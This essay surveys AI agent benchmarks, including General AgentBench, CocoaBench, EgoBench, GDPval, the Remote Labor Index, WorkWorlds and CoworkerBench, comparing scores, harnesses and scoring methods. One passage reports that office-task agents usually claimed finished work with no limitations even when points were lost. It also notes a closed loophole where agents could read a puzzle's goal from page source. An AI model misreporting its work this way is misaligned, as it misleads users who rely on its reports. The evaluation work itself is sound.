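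Li and colleagues also counted how often Gemini 2.5 Flash called tools from outside a task's own benchmark. These made up about 5% of its calls on SWE-bench Verified, 40% on τ²-bench and 50% on WebVoyager. The researchers attribute the losses to confusion about tools where such calls were common, and to the longer context where they were rare. The count is only weak evidence for this, because calls to tools from other benchmarks also produced the gains on search.

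The instructions are another possible cause. With the shared list, every task comes with the same general system prompt, which includes a warning against repeating successful calls. Li and colleagues do not report a control that keeps this prompt and changes only the tools. A general prompt can also contradict a benchmark's own instructions. Kapoor and colleagues describe such a conflict on AssistantBench, a web benchmark. Its instructions were to return a blank answer when the information could not be found, but the harness instructed agents to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models then returned an explanation, which counted as a wrong answer.

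*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested models on 500 questions, with and without a related tool that the questions did not require. Models gave 1,056 fewer answers in total when they had the tool, so even one extra tool can do harm. Adding a sentence about the tool's scope to the system prompt raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 percentage points, though models then used the tool less on some questions that did need it. A better prompt might therefore recover part of the performance that models lost in General AgentBench.

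Sampling error makes individual scores in the table uncertain. Li and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of about ±18 points for τ²-bench scores, which are based on 50 tasks. GPT-5's fall of 28 points is larger than that, but the falls of one or two points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next could easily be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, one task is worth two points. The overall decline is much more certain, because 60 of the 70 scores fell, which would rarely happen by chance.

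### Newer models and longer lists

Nobody appears to have rerun General AgentBench on 2026 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, already scored almost as well on average with the shared set of tools, so the strongest current models may well cope better than most of the ten models tested. Other tests with somewhat newer models suggest that long tool lists were still a problem in mid-2026.

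*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that use tools from 121 MCP servers. A task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts. In the main test, agents received the tools they needed plus a fixed set of decoys, and the best models solved about half the tasks. When agents had to find the tools in a catalogue of 1,168, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points and the differences between models largely disappeared. A benchmark that supplies the right tools may therefore show differences between models that would perform about equally badly if they had to find the tools themselves.

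People seem to manage long lists of tools. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents descriptions of more than 300 tools at once and 47 tasks, such as sending a message to a contact whom the user has blocked. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 55.3%. Three volunteers with experience of agents received the same instructions and tool descriptions, had one attempt per task, and averaged 93.6%. The tasks also involve long dependent sequences and simulated tool failures, so the length of the list accounts for only part of the gap.

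*MCPAgentBench* (2025), however, tested three models with different numbers of candidate tools and found only a slight decline in performance as the number grew. One of the three, DeepSeek-V3.2, briefly improved.

### Longer runs and repeated tries

Li and colleagues also tested whether more computation could make up for the difficulty. They first made agents work longer by prompting them to check their reasoning and continue whenever they tried to finish before using a set amount of context. Qwen3-235B's score on search tasks rose from 5.1% with 64,000 tokens to 20.1% with 112,000, then fell to 18.1% with 128,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash only got worse on tool use, falling from 48.9% with 64,000 tokens to 30.3% with 128,000.

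Agents failed some tasks with a larger budget that they had solved with a smaller one. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the accumulated history, which interferes with reasoning that was correct earlier. Each budget was also tested in a new run, so some of these failures are ordinary variation between runs. Outside feedback on the agent's progress raised scores but did not prevent the decline.

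General AgentBench also let five models try each task up to four times. The share of tasks with at least one success, pass@4, was about 50% higher on average than the success rate of a single try. But an agent at work has to choose which attempt to keep, and the models chose badly. On tool use, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.1% with one try and 80.9% when at least one success in four tries counted. When it compared its four attempts in pairs and kept the winner, it scored 56.0%, which is lower than its score with one try. When GPT-5 judged the attempts instead, it usually did worse than the models judging their own.

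### Crowded tools, single abilities

A shared list of tools does not change what the tasks need. A τ²-bench customer still wants a service that the customer-service tools can provide, and a SWE-bench bug still requires a code change. General AgentBench therefore tests whether an agent can find the right tools among many and keep to them, which most single-ability benchmarks don't test. It seldom tests whether the agent can use the result of one kind of work in another. The search agents that borrowed tools came closest to doing this, but their tasks could be solved without it.

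Kamiński and colleagues' results suggest that joining steps is harder for agents than picking the right tool, at least when they can see the tools they need. Across the 24 models, accuracy was 39% on tasks that need a chain of one or two tools, 23% with three or four, and 13% with five or more. Tasks built around decoys or tools with the same name were among the easiest, at about 40%. Tasks that require agents to choose among several servers and combine their tools were the hardest, at about 14%. Agents called the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2% of runs.

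Part of this difference may come from the scoring. To keep conditions identical, DynamicMCPBench replays tool results recorded during an earlier successful run and returns an error when an agent takes a route outside the recording. Longer tasks allow more such routes, so the scoring probably marks more correct work on them as failed. The benchmark also builds its tasks from language models' successful runs, and every step is a tool call. Requiring the agent to read an image or write a working program as well would add kinds of difficulty that a longer chain of calls does not.

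## CocoaBench: tasks that need vision, search and code together

CocoaBench, unlike General AgentBench, consists almost entirely of tasks in which an agent has to use the result of one kind of work in another. *CocoaBench* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes 153 human-written tasks on subjects such as shopping, travel, science and logic puzzles. The team marked each task with which of three abilities it needs: vision (getting information from images, videos or screens), search (finding and analysing information on the internet) and coding (writing a program where that makes the answer more reliable).

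Of CocoaBench's 153 tasks, 150 (98%) need at least two of vision, search and coding, and 42 need all three. In one task, the agent gets a photo of two singers at a Grammy ceremony and must find how many awards they won between them from 2020 to 2023. One agent recognised Billie Eilish but mistook Lana Del Rey for Taylor Swift, so it looked up Swift's awards and answered 3 instead of 7.

*Towards General Agent with Compositional Cognitive Abilities* (2025), an essay that accompanied an early 25-task version of CocoaBench, argues for mixing abilities because developers can raise their scores on a single-environment benchmark by building a fixed procedure for that environment. The procedure may then break when a task suddenly involves spreadsheets. CocoaBench therefore supplies only an instruction, with links to any files, and lets the agent choose its tools.

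### Checking the price instead of the steps

The main example in CocoaBench's release post (2026) is an online shopping task. The agent must interpret the user's request, operate a shop's website and report the final price. The post lists vision, search, coding and control of a graphical interface among the skills required. A short script verifies the price.

Checking the steps would be much harder. One agent might use the site's search box, another its menus, and a third a program that reads the pages, and the script would have to accept all of them. The script can check the price instead because most mistakes change it. If a user asked for the cheapest way to buy two kilograms of coffee, an agent that chose the wrong bag size, overlooked a discount or bought one bag too few would usually report a different total.

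The check can pass an agent that reaches the right answer by a wrong method. Hao and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that two team members had read 70 successful runs looking for such cases and found two. In one, GPT-5.4 misidentified an artist and miscounted the awards, but reached the correct total of six by accident. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a street-view puzzle in one step without using any tools, probably from memory. A rate of about 3% is reassuring, though the sample is small and the team was checking its own work. Checking only the final price also misses side effects. An agent that changed the user's delivery address would still pass, whereas ThinkingBox's comparison of complete records would catch the change.

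The team closed other loopholes during development. In one task, the agent has to discover the hidden goal of a sliding-tile puzzle and then solve it in as few moves as possible. At first, agents could have read the goal in the web page's source code, so the team moved the puzzle to a server that issues a code based on the exact sequence of moves. One agent found the shortest solution, 28 moves, but entered it in a session that already contained its trial moves, so it received the wrong code and failed.

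### The same model in different harnesses

CocoaBench tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three harnesses each. The four harnesses used in total were Claude Code, Codex (OpenAI's coding product), OpenClaw (an open-source agent for personal computers) and CocoaAgent (the team's own simple harness).

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 45.1% | not tested |
| Claude Code | not tested | 25.5% |
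| OpenClaw | 45.1% | 34.0% |
| CocoaAgent | 36.6% | 15.7% |

No system scored above 45.1%. In CocoaAgent, the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 scored 11.8% and 9.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has two published scores in CocoaAgent, 26.1% in the paper and 30.7% in the team's later breakdown. OpenAI's Deep Research, which specialises in web research, scored 3.3%.

On CocoaBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more than twice as many tasks in OpenClaw as in CocoaAgent. This 18-point gap is larger than any that Liu and Han found on bug-fixing tasks. A likely reason is that fixing bugs needs little beyond a command line, while on CocoaBench the harness also determines how the model sees pages and images.

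The coding harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, did well outside programming. Each beat CocoaAgent with the same model, though Claude Code trailed OpenClaw by 8.5 points. Codex was also the cheapest way to run GPT-5.4, at $0.75 per task compared with $1.09 for OpenClaw and $2.31 for CocoaAgent. Codex and OpenClaw each completed 69 tasks with GPT-5.4. Codex completed 23 of the 42 tasks that need all three abilities and OpenClaw completed 16, but OpenClaw did better on every group of tasks that needs only two.

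Nobody appears to have published CocoaBench scores for models newer than these. The 45.1% dates from spring 2026, and the strongest current models may well do much better.

### Taking away one ability at a time

One reviewer called the claim that the tasks require a combination of abilities "under-tested", because a single accuracy figure cannot establish it. Hao and colleagues responded by running GPT-5.4 in CocoaAgent with some of its tools removed. It completed 56 tasks with all its tools, 36 without tools for running code, 43 without internet access beyond the pages named in the instructions, and 55 without tools for taking screenshots and viewing images.

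The last result does not fit the team's labels, which mark vision as necessary in 127 of the 153 tasks. If the labels were right, an agent without vision could complete at most 26 tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 55, so at least 29 of its successes were on tasks labelled as needing vision. It wrote programs to extract text from images and frames from videos. In successful runs, this took about 1.7 times as many output tokens and 1.75 times as many tool calls as working with vision. The reviewer suggested that vision makes agents more efficient but is not necessary.

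Whether character recognition inside a program counts as vision depends partly on the definition. Either way, the labels describe how a person would do the task, and an agent may use fewer abilities or a different combination. Small differences between these runs mean little. In another test, an agent that could read the text and structure of web pages but not take screenshots scored 40.5%, higher than the agent with every tool.

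Removing a tool shows how much the agent relies on it, but not why the agent failed the other 97 tasks when it had all its tools.

### A weak part or a failed combination

Two agents can both score 45% on combined tasks for different reasons. One might search and code perfectly but misread 55% of the images. The other might do every part perfectly in isolation but lose track of its results when it has to connect them. Better vision would help only the first agent, but their identical scores don't show this.

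Hao and colleagues tried to find the causes by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 712 failed runs from six models. It assigned 54% of the labels to reasoning and planning, 29% to vision and 17% to tool use. The labelling model read a text record with the screenshots removed, which makes it harder to judge whether an agent misread an image. On 50 runs, its labels overlapped with those of human annotators by 72% before they discussed their differences.

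The CocoaBench paper gives two diagnoses for what appears to be the same mistake. In a task about a business dashboard, an agent answered that May had the highest profit margin, at 26.0%. One passage treats this as correct and says the agent's error was omitting the second half of the answer. Another gives the correct answer as March, at 15.3%, and says the error was reading the underlying data instead of looking at the chart. Even with a correct diagnosis, a tester would know only where the run went wrong, not whether the agent could have done that step in isolation.

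A better design would test each part of a task on the same items as the whole task. For the Grammy task, the parts could be naming the singers in the photo, finding the awards of two named singers, and adding up a given list of awards. Each part would start from correct inputs, so earlier mistakes could not affect it. The same model would then attempt the whole task in the same harness, and testers would run each test several times.

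Suppose an agent attempts 100 such tasks and succeeds at the vision part on 80, the search part on 90 and the coding part on 90. If completing a task required only succeeding at all three parts, the agent would complete between 60 and 80 of the 100 tasks, depending on how much its failures overlapped.

If the agent completes 45 whole tasks, it must have failed at least 15 in which it could do every part, so it has trouble combining the parts. If it completes 70, the totals don't show whether combining the parts caused any failures, and the testers have to compare the tasks one by one. If they find that all three parts succeeded on 75 tasks, at least five failures came from the combination. If the agent completes 88, it has found a way to do some tasks without relying on its weakest part, as GPT-5.4 did when it processed images with code, and the testers' division of the tasks doesn't match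 how the agent does them.

Dividing a task into parts does some of the planning for the agent, so a gap between its scores on the parts and on the whole task can reflect poor planning as well as lost or garbled results. Testers could check for poor planning by adding a version of the task that lists the steps without their answers and seeing whether the agent's score rises. In EmbodiedLab, describing the method did not raise success rates, which suggested that the agents' weakness was in the physical operations. Nobody appears to have tested CocoaBench this way, so its scores do not show how much of the difficulty comes from combining abilities.

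### Video, tools and a customer in EgoBench

*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,590 tasks built around videos of 10 to 30 seconds, filmed from the wearer's point of view in kitchens, shops, restaurants, warehouses and homes. In one task, a simulated customer refers to a bottle of wine in the video. If it costs more than $100, the agent must add the cheapest sweet wine of the same origin to the cart. The agent has to recognise the bottle, look up its price and origin, check whether the price is above $100, search for sweet wines, and update the cart.

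The customer behaves in one of three ways. In the easy mode, it makes its requests over several turns. In the hard mode, it may be impatient, add irrelevant details or end the conversation. In the static mode, it gives the whole request at once and the agent works alone. An agent succeeds only if it makes all the tool calls that the annotators consider necessary and leaves the database in the correct state.

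The best of eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 34.95% over the three modes, with 36.2% in the easy mode, 27.0% in the hard mode and 41.6% in the static mode. Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 24.8% in the easy mode to 8.3% in the static mode. Liu and colleagues explain that a customer who makes one request at a time does some of the agent's planning and can point out its mistakes. Conversation thus hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro and helped Qwen3.6-Plus, which a score for conversation alone would not have predicted.

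The two conditions for success also help in assessing CocoaBench's method of checking only the outcome. In the static mode, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the correct final state in 52.7% of tasks, but it also made all the necessary calls in only 41.6%. About a fifth of its correct outcomes therefore lacked at least one call the annotators considered necessary. Some of these may be valid routes that the annotators missed. Others may be luck, since an agent that assumes the wine costs more than $100 without checking will fill the cart correctly whenever that is true. CocoaBench's answers, such as exact prices, are harder to reach by luck.

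Most failures in EgoBench came from misunderstanding the video or from faulty logic. The models did worst on restaurant tasks, with an average success rate of 9.1%, compared with 22.9% for household tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to crowded menus and to requests with many conditions, such as allergies and nutrition. A version of the restaurant tasks that named the dish in words would separate the two causes.

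### Office work in a browser

Some combined tasks are now easy for the best agents. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks that agents had to complete in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. In a simplified example, an agent has to fill in a missing total for June. It reads three amounts from the screen, clicks the empty cell, types 200 and saves. A program then checks that the cell contains 200 and that no other cell has changed.

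GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. The program gives partial credit, so 98% is the average share of points earned, not the share of perfect files. Two tasks that require following a drawn line account for most of the missing points, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair way to separate the top models on browser use.

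Five of the tested models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. In the seven models that the company audited, misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points. Perception was therefore the main weakness, as it was in many of EgoBench's failures, but the best models lost very few points to it. Artificial Analysis also gave agents the same tasks with code tools instead of a browser, which changes how they read and edit the files. The top models scored only two to three points higher with code tools, though working through the browser cost two to three times as much.

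The agents, like those in ThinkingBox, judged their own work poorly. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations, so a user relying on these reports would learn of few of the errors.

The office results are good evidence that agents can combine reading a screen, planning edits and operating software. They do not show that newer models would do equally well on CocoaBench, because the agents receive the right files and a short brief and never have to search the web for missing facts. The models are also newer than those tested on CocoaBench, so the difference in scores reflects both better models and different tasks.

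The same company's other tests suggest that performance still depends heavily on the kind of task. On a set of 80 analyst questions that require the agent to interpret sources and decide which exceptions apply, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% correctly in all five attempts, according to Artificial Analysis. AA-Briefcase projects also spread the evidence over thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, the best model at the benchmark's launch in June 2026, met every criterion on only 3% of its tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

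## GDPval and WorkWorlds: files picked for the task, or everything an employee can see

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the two best-known benchmarks of professional work, give the agent the right files with each request, as Artificial Analysis' office tasks do. An employee usually has to find those files among hundreds of others on a shared drive. WorkWorlds, published in September 2026, measures how much this difference matters by running the same agents on the same tasks under both conditions.

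### Professional deliverables with the files attached

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built GDPval by asking professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task has a request, usually some reference files chosen by the task's author, and the deliverable a professional produced, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The scores come from a public set of 220 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each on average.

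In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. According to the summary in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the agent receives the request and a spreadsheet of prices, and returns an Excel file. It has to look up some World Health Organization standards on the web, but it doesn't have to find the price list or check whether it is current.

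Another professional from the same occupation then receives the request and the files, and ranks the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the grader judges its work at least as good as the human's. The blinding is imperfect, since Grok sometimes named itself in its answers. Graders also often disagree, with two experts giving the same verdict 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5.

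Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score when GDPval launched, 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rates newer models on the same 220 tasks but compares them with one another, not with people. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, but their margins of error, about 25 points each way, overlap. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that a panel of judges makes the comparisons and that one DeepSeek model's rating is fixed at 1600 to anchor the scale. The ratings cannot be converted into a share of comparisons won against experts.

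Even a share won against experts needs some translation before it describes a saving. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the work personally if it is not good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time for the review, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the professional needs alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, w was 39.0% and H was 404 minutes. T is therefore about 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast, although the model by itself was 90 times as fast. The estimate leaves out the time somebody spends gathering the files and writing a complete request.

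GDPval also tested GPT-5 on prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average, which left out details such as where in the reference files to look, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The files stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would do if it had to find them.

### Whole freelance projects

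The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of jobs that clients have already paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, and each includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project (the median was 11.5), and the average project cost $633.

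In one architecture project, the client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The agent has to produce a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. Three judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

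The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, gives rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These models are still the top three on Scale Labs' leaderboard.

Part of the rise comes from giving the agents more time, money and tools. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project and, according to Brand and Burnham, one hour. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150, compared with $50 for the other two, because its tokens cost more.

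### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons and in 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. The benchmarks differ in several ways at once.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Written by professionals from their own work | Completed freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, design, audio |
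| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only those needed | Only those needed |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The kind of output probably explains the most. Brand and Burnham point out that over half of GDPval's tasks are research, and that models are generally weaker at multimedia work than at text. For example, GPT-5.5's image for the bathroom project looked good, but an image generator had made it, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. At launch, Scale Labs attributed 45.6% of failures to amateurish quality and 35.7% to incomplete work, such as cut-off videos.

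Working on a Linux desktop also makes the tasks harder for the agents, because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on it. A freelancer would have had the right software, but the agents have to use substitutes that Brand and Burnham consider less capable.

Project length is a weaker explanation than it seems. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken a person longer. The models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

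The judging may contribute a little. A GDPval grader can prefer the better of two flawed reports, whereas a Remote Labor Index judge also has to consider whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety could not automate this judgment. Its AI judge, calibrated on older models, passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human judges passed. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

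Finding files can't explain the difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because neither benchmark requires it. Brand and Burnham think leaving this step out is fairly realistic for freelancers, whose projects come with little context, but not for office workers. They compare both benchmarks with APEX-Agents, in which bankers, consultants and lawyers deliberately included duplicates and files from unrelated projects. In February 2026, the best score on APEX-Agents was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. But APEX-Agents also has different tasks and scoring, so we can't tell how much the extra files lowered its score.

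### A company that exists before the task

Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, isolate this effect by changing only the files. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company, PharmaCo, from records that a real company donated, and rewrote them so that none matches a real product or person.

What an agent sees depends on the version of the company's records, the date and the employee's seat, meaning a position with its permissions. For example, an agent can't yet see an approval that takes effect next week. Hua and Lian used six seats in areas such as manufacturing and quality control. Each seat gives access to hundreds of files, and two give access to 775. Hua and Lian rebuilt the company three times to check that it always came out identical.

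Two experts with more than ten years in the industry wrote eight tasks about real events at the company, such as an audit of a supplier's change and a reply to a regulator. The tasks have 72 criteria, between five and 14 per task, for judging whether the content of the agent's document is ready for sign-off. Two other experts then checked whether the employee's files contained enough evidence for each criterion and found one gap, which Hua and Lian filled.

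Each of the two task writers also picked the files for every task, as the author of a GDPval task does. They could choose from the company's existing files but not summarise, rename or reorganise them. They picked seven to 11 files per task, with a median of nine. For the two largest seats, this was about 1% of what the employee could see.

Hua and Lian ran Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol on all eight tasks. Each agent did each task four times with everything the employee could see and twice with the files each expert picked. That made eight runs per agent on each task, or 192 in total. The instructions, criteria and time limits were the same in both conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol graded most of the criteria without knowing which condition a run came from, and human experts agreed with 93.8% of the 240 verdicts they checked.

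The researchers also recorded whether the agent had read the evidence for each criterion. Opening the necessary files counted, but seeing their names in a list did not.

### Finding the evidence and using it

| | Expert's selection | Everything the employee can see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Needed evidence read | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed when the evidence was read | 82.7% | 84.2% |
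| Files and records opened per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |
| Tool calls before first finding the evidence | 7.8 | 12.1 |

With the full set of files, agents worked longer and read the needed evidence less often, and their pass rate on the criteria was 8.7 points lower. Once they had read the evidence, they did about equally well with either set of files.

Hua and Lian calculated what agents would have scored with all the files if they had found the evidence as often as they did in the experts' selections. With all the files, agents passed 84.2% of criteria when they had read the evidence and 23.2% when they had not, since an agent can sometimes reach the right result by another route. If they had read the evidence 90.4% of the time, the pass rate would have been

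0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23.2% ≈ 78.4%

This is slightly higher than the rate with the experts' selections, so the difference in finding evidence could account for the whole drop.

The calculation does not prove that the extra files were harmless once an agent had found the evidence. Agents searching hundreds of files may have found the evidence for easier criteria, which would raise the 84.2%. Similarly, Hua and Lian call the comparison descriptive because agents read different evidence in the two conditions.

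Although only about one file in a hundred was relevant, the agents read the needed evidence for almost three quarters of the criteria. The loss of 8.7 points is small compared with what several models lost in General AgentBench when they had to choose from 301 tools, though the two scores measure different things.

The effect on finished documents could be larger, because an employee needs all the criteria to pass. A task has nine criteria on average. If each passed independently 76.7% of the time, all nine would pass in about 9% of runs, compared with about 3% if each passed 68.0% of the time. Criteria in the same run probably tend to pass or fail together, so the true shares are likely to be higher, but the relative gap between them could still be wide.

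### When the selection made a task harder

In seven of the eight tasks, agents passed more criteria with the files experts selected than with the full set. The gain was largest in the supplier-change audit, where the pass rate rose from 59.4% to 86.5%. In the eighth task, validation defense, the pass rate fell from 78.7% to 65.7%, and both experts' selections did worse than the full set, by 8.3 and 17.6 points.

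Agents read the needed evidence 78.5% of the time in both conditions of this task, so the difference arose afterwards. When they had all the files, they passed 92.9% of the criteria whose evidence they had read, compared with 78.6% when they had only an expert's selection. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that help an agent understand the evidence. For example, a test report might show an unusual result that a memo in another folder explains. An expert who already knows the explanation might pick only the report, and an agent without the memo might then misjudge the result.

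They did not test this by adding the missing records and rerunning the task. The result also comes from a single task with 12 runs per condition, so chance may have contributed, though this is somewhat less likely because both selections did worse.

In a second, clearer case, the task about replying to a regulator, one expert's selection lacked a document that all 14 criteria depended on, so an agent could not have found enough evidence for any of them. Hua and Lian found the omission when they rechecked every selection before the runs, and the expert then added the file. The omission may have arisen earlier, when they merged the two experts' versions of the tasks. Without the recheck, the benchmark would have recorded failures that no agent could have avoided, much like those on SWE-bench tasks whose tests check for unstated requirements.

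### How much depends on who chose the files

The two experts' selections raised the average pass rate by similar amounts, 9.1 and 8.2 points. But within a single task, switching from one selection to the other moved the pass rate up or down by an average of 6.6 points. Hua and Lian note that this is a third of the 19.8-point gap between the strongest and weakest agents when the agents had all the files. They conclude that benchmark builders should report how they chose the files and, where possible, test what happens when somebody else chooses.

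The advice is sensible, but the figure of 6.6 overstates the effect of the choice. In three of the eight tasks, the experts had picked the same files. One of these, the shelf-life assessment, had the largest difference, 13.3 points, which can only be variation between runs. Each expert's selection had six runs of this task, with five criteria each, so 13.3 points is four verdicts out of 30. An average that ignores the direction of the differences would be above zero even if the experts had agreed on every file.

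More runs of the tasks with identical selections would show how much results ordinarily vary, and any variation beyond that could be attributed to the expert. So far, it is only clear that reasonable experts choose differently in more than half of the tasks.

### Same ranking, different gaps

| Agent | Everything the employee can see | Expert's selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% | 6.2 |
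| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% | 6.9 |

The three agents ranked in the same order in both conditions. Grok 4.6 gained about twice as much from the experts' selections as either of the others, so its gap behind Claude Opus 5 shrank from 14.2 to 7.7 points and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 5.6 to 11.4. A company that used the selected-file scores to decide whether Opus 5 was worth a higher price would have underestimated its advantage over Grok.

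Hua and Lian think that Opus 5's advantage over Grok comes largely from finding evidence. Their figures support a more moderate claim, because just over half of the gap remained when experts selected the files. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, apparently had more trouble using evidence than finding it. With the selected files, it read the needed evidence 22.3 points more often, the largest improvement of the three models, but it stayed about 19 points behind Opus 5. A score from either condition alone would not distinguish trouble finding evidence from trouble using it.

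Each agent ran in a different coding harness (Claude Code, Cursor or Codex), so the gaps between agents partly reflect the harnesses. The best agent also changed in three of the eight tasks, but each of those comparisons uses only 20 to 56 verdicts per agent and condition.

The main source of uncertainty is that the experiment covers only eight tasks at one company, in an industry with unusually long documents. The 95% interval for the 8.7-point drop runs from 1.0 to 15.6, so the true drop could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. Leaving out any one task gives an estimate between 6.4 and 11.8 points, which suggests that no single task produced the drop. The difference in reading evidence is a firmer finding, because its interval, 10.3 to 24.3 points, is further from zero. A larger study would be expensive, since this one cost about $18,000 and took the experts roughly 110 hours.

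The experiment also compares only two extremes, about nine files and all of them, so it does not show how agents would do with 50 well-chosen files. Those might include the background that was apparently missing in validation defense, without making the search as long as a search through all of them.

PharmaCo is easier than a real workplace in one respect, because its records don't change during a run and the agent never has to deal with a protocol being revised while relying on it. It is also harder, because the agent can see every file but has no colleagues to ask. An employee who could not find the right protocol among 775 files would probably ask the person who wrote it.

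## CoworkerBench: work that depends on other people

CoworkerBench, from November 2026, measures how well agents handle work that requires help from colleagues, who may be busy, may not know the answer or may not be allowed to share it.

### Technical and organizational difficulty

Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical from organizational difficulty in *Harder Than the Task*. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is for someone who already has a clear goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty arises when someone has to get some of these from other people, or fit the task around what others are doing.

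An engineer who solves a complex problem from a complete specification faces mostly technical difficulty, while a human resources employee who has to determine employees' service dates after a merger faces mostly organizational difficulty. Calculating the dates is simple, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may disagree, some of the information may be confidential, and a deadline may affect whom to contact first. The number of people involved matters less than how much the task depends on them. For example, a task that needs one reluctant manager's approval can be harder than one that ten people can split into independent parts.

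The paper surveys 522 prominent benchmarks for six organizational conditions: activities that depend on one another, scattered information, limited authority, timing, conflicting interests, and changes during the work. The designers of only 118 (23%) claim to include any of the six. Limited authority usually takes the form of a written policy, like the one in τ-bench, and scattered information usually means documents that the agent has to reconcile. Colleagues are almost absent. Because the count relies on designers' claims, some of the 118 may barely test the condition claimed, and other benchmarks may test one that their designers don't mention. Barres and Barton also helped build CoworkerBench, which gives them an interest in showing a gap.

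### TheAgentCompany, two years later

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier simulated workplace. The agent works at a small software company with internal websites, a chat service and 17 colleagues played by a language model. The tasks mix programming and office work. The colleagues mostly supply information, though a few tasks require the agent to negotiate a colleague's request down to fit a budget. The environment resets for each task and, as Hua and Lian point out, the company has no history of past operations.

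*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models on 174 CoworkerBench tasks. With only a command line, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50.6% and GPT-5.5 completed 47.7%. With 60 purpose-built tools and no command line, they completed 24.1% and 25.3%. The choice of tools therefore mattered far more than the choice between these two models.

Mak et al. also had to repair the simulated colleagues, who missed messages, stopped too early or relied on outdated information. These faults may have caused some of the failures in earlier TheAgentCompany results. Much of the effort in designing CoworkerBench went into preventing this problem.

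### A job for a day

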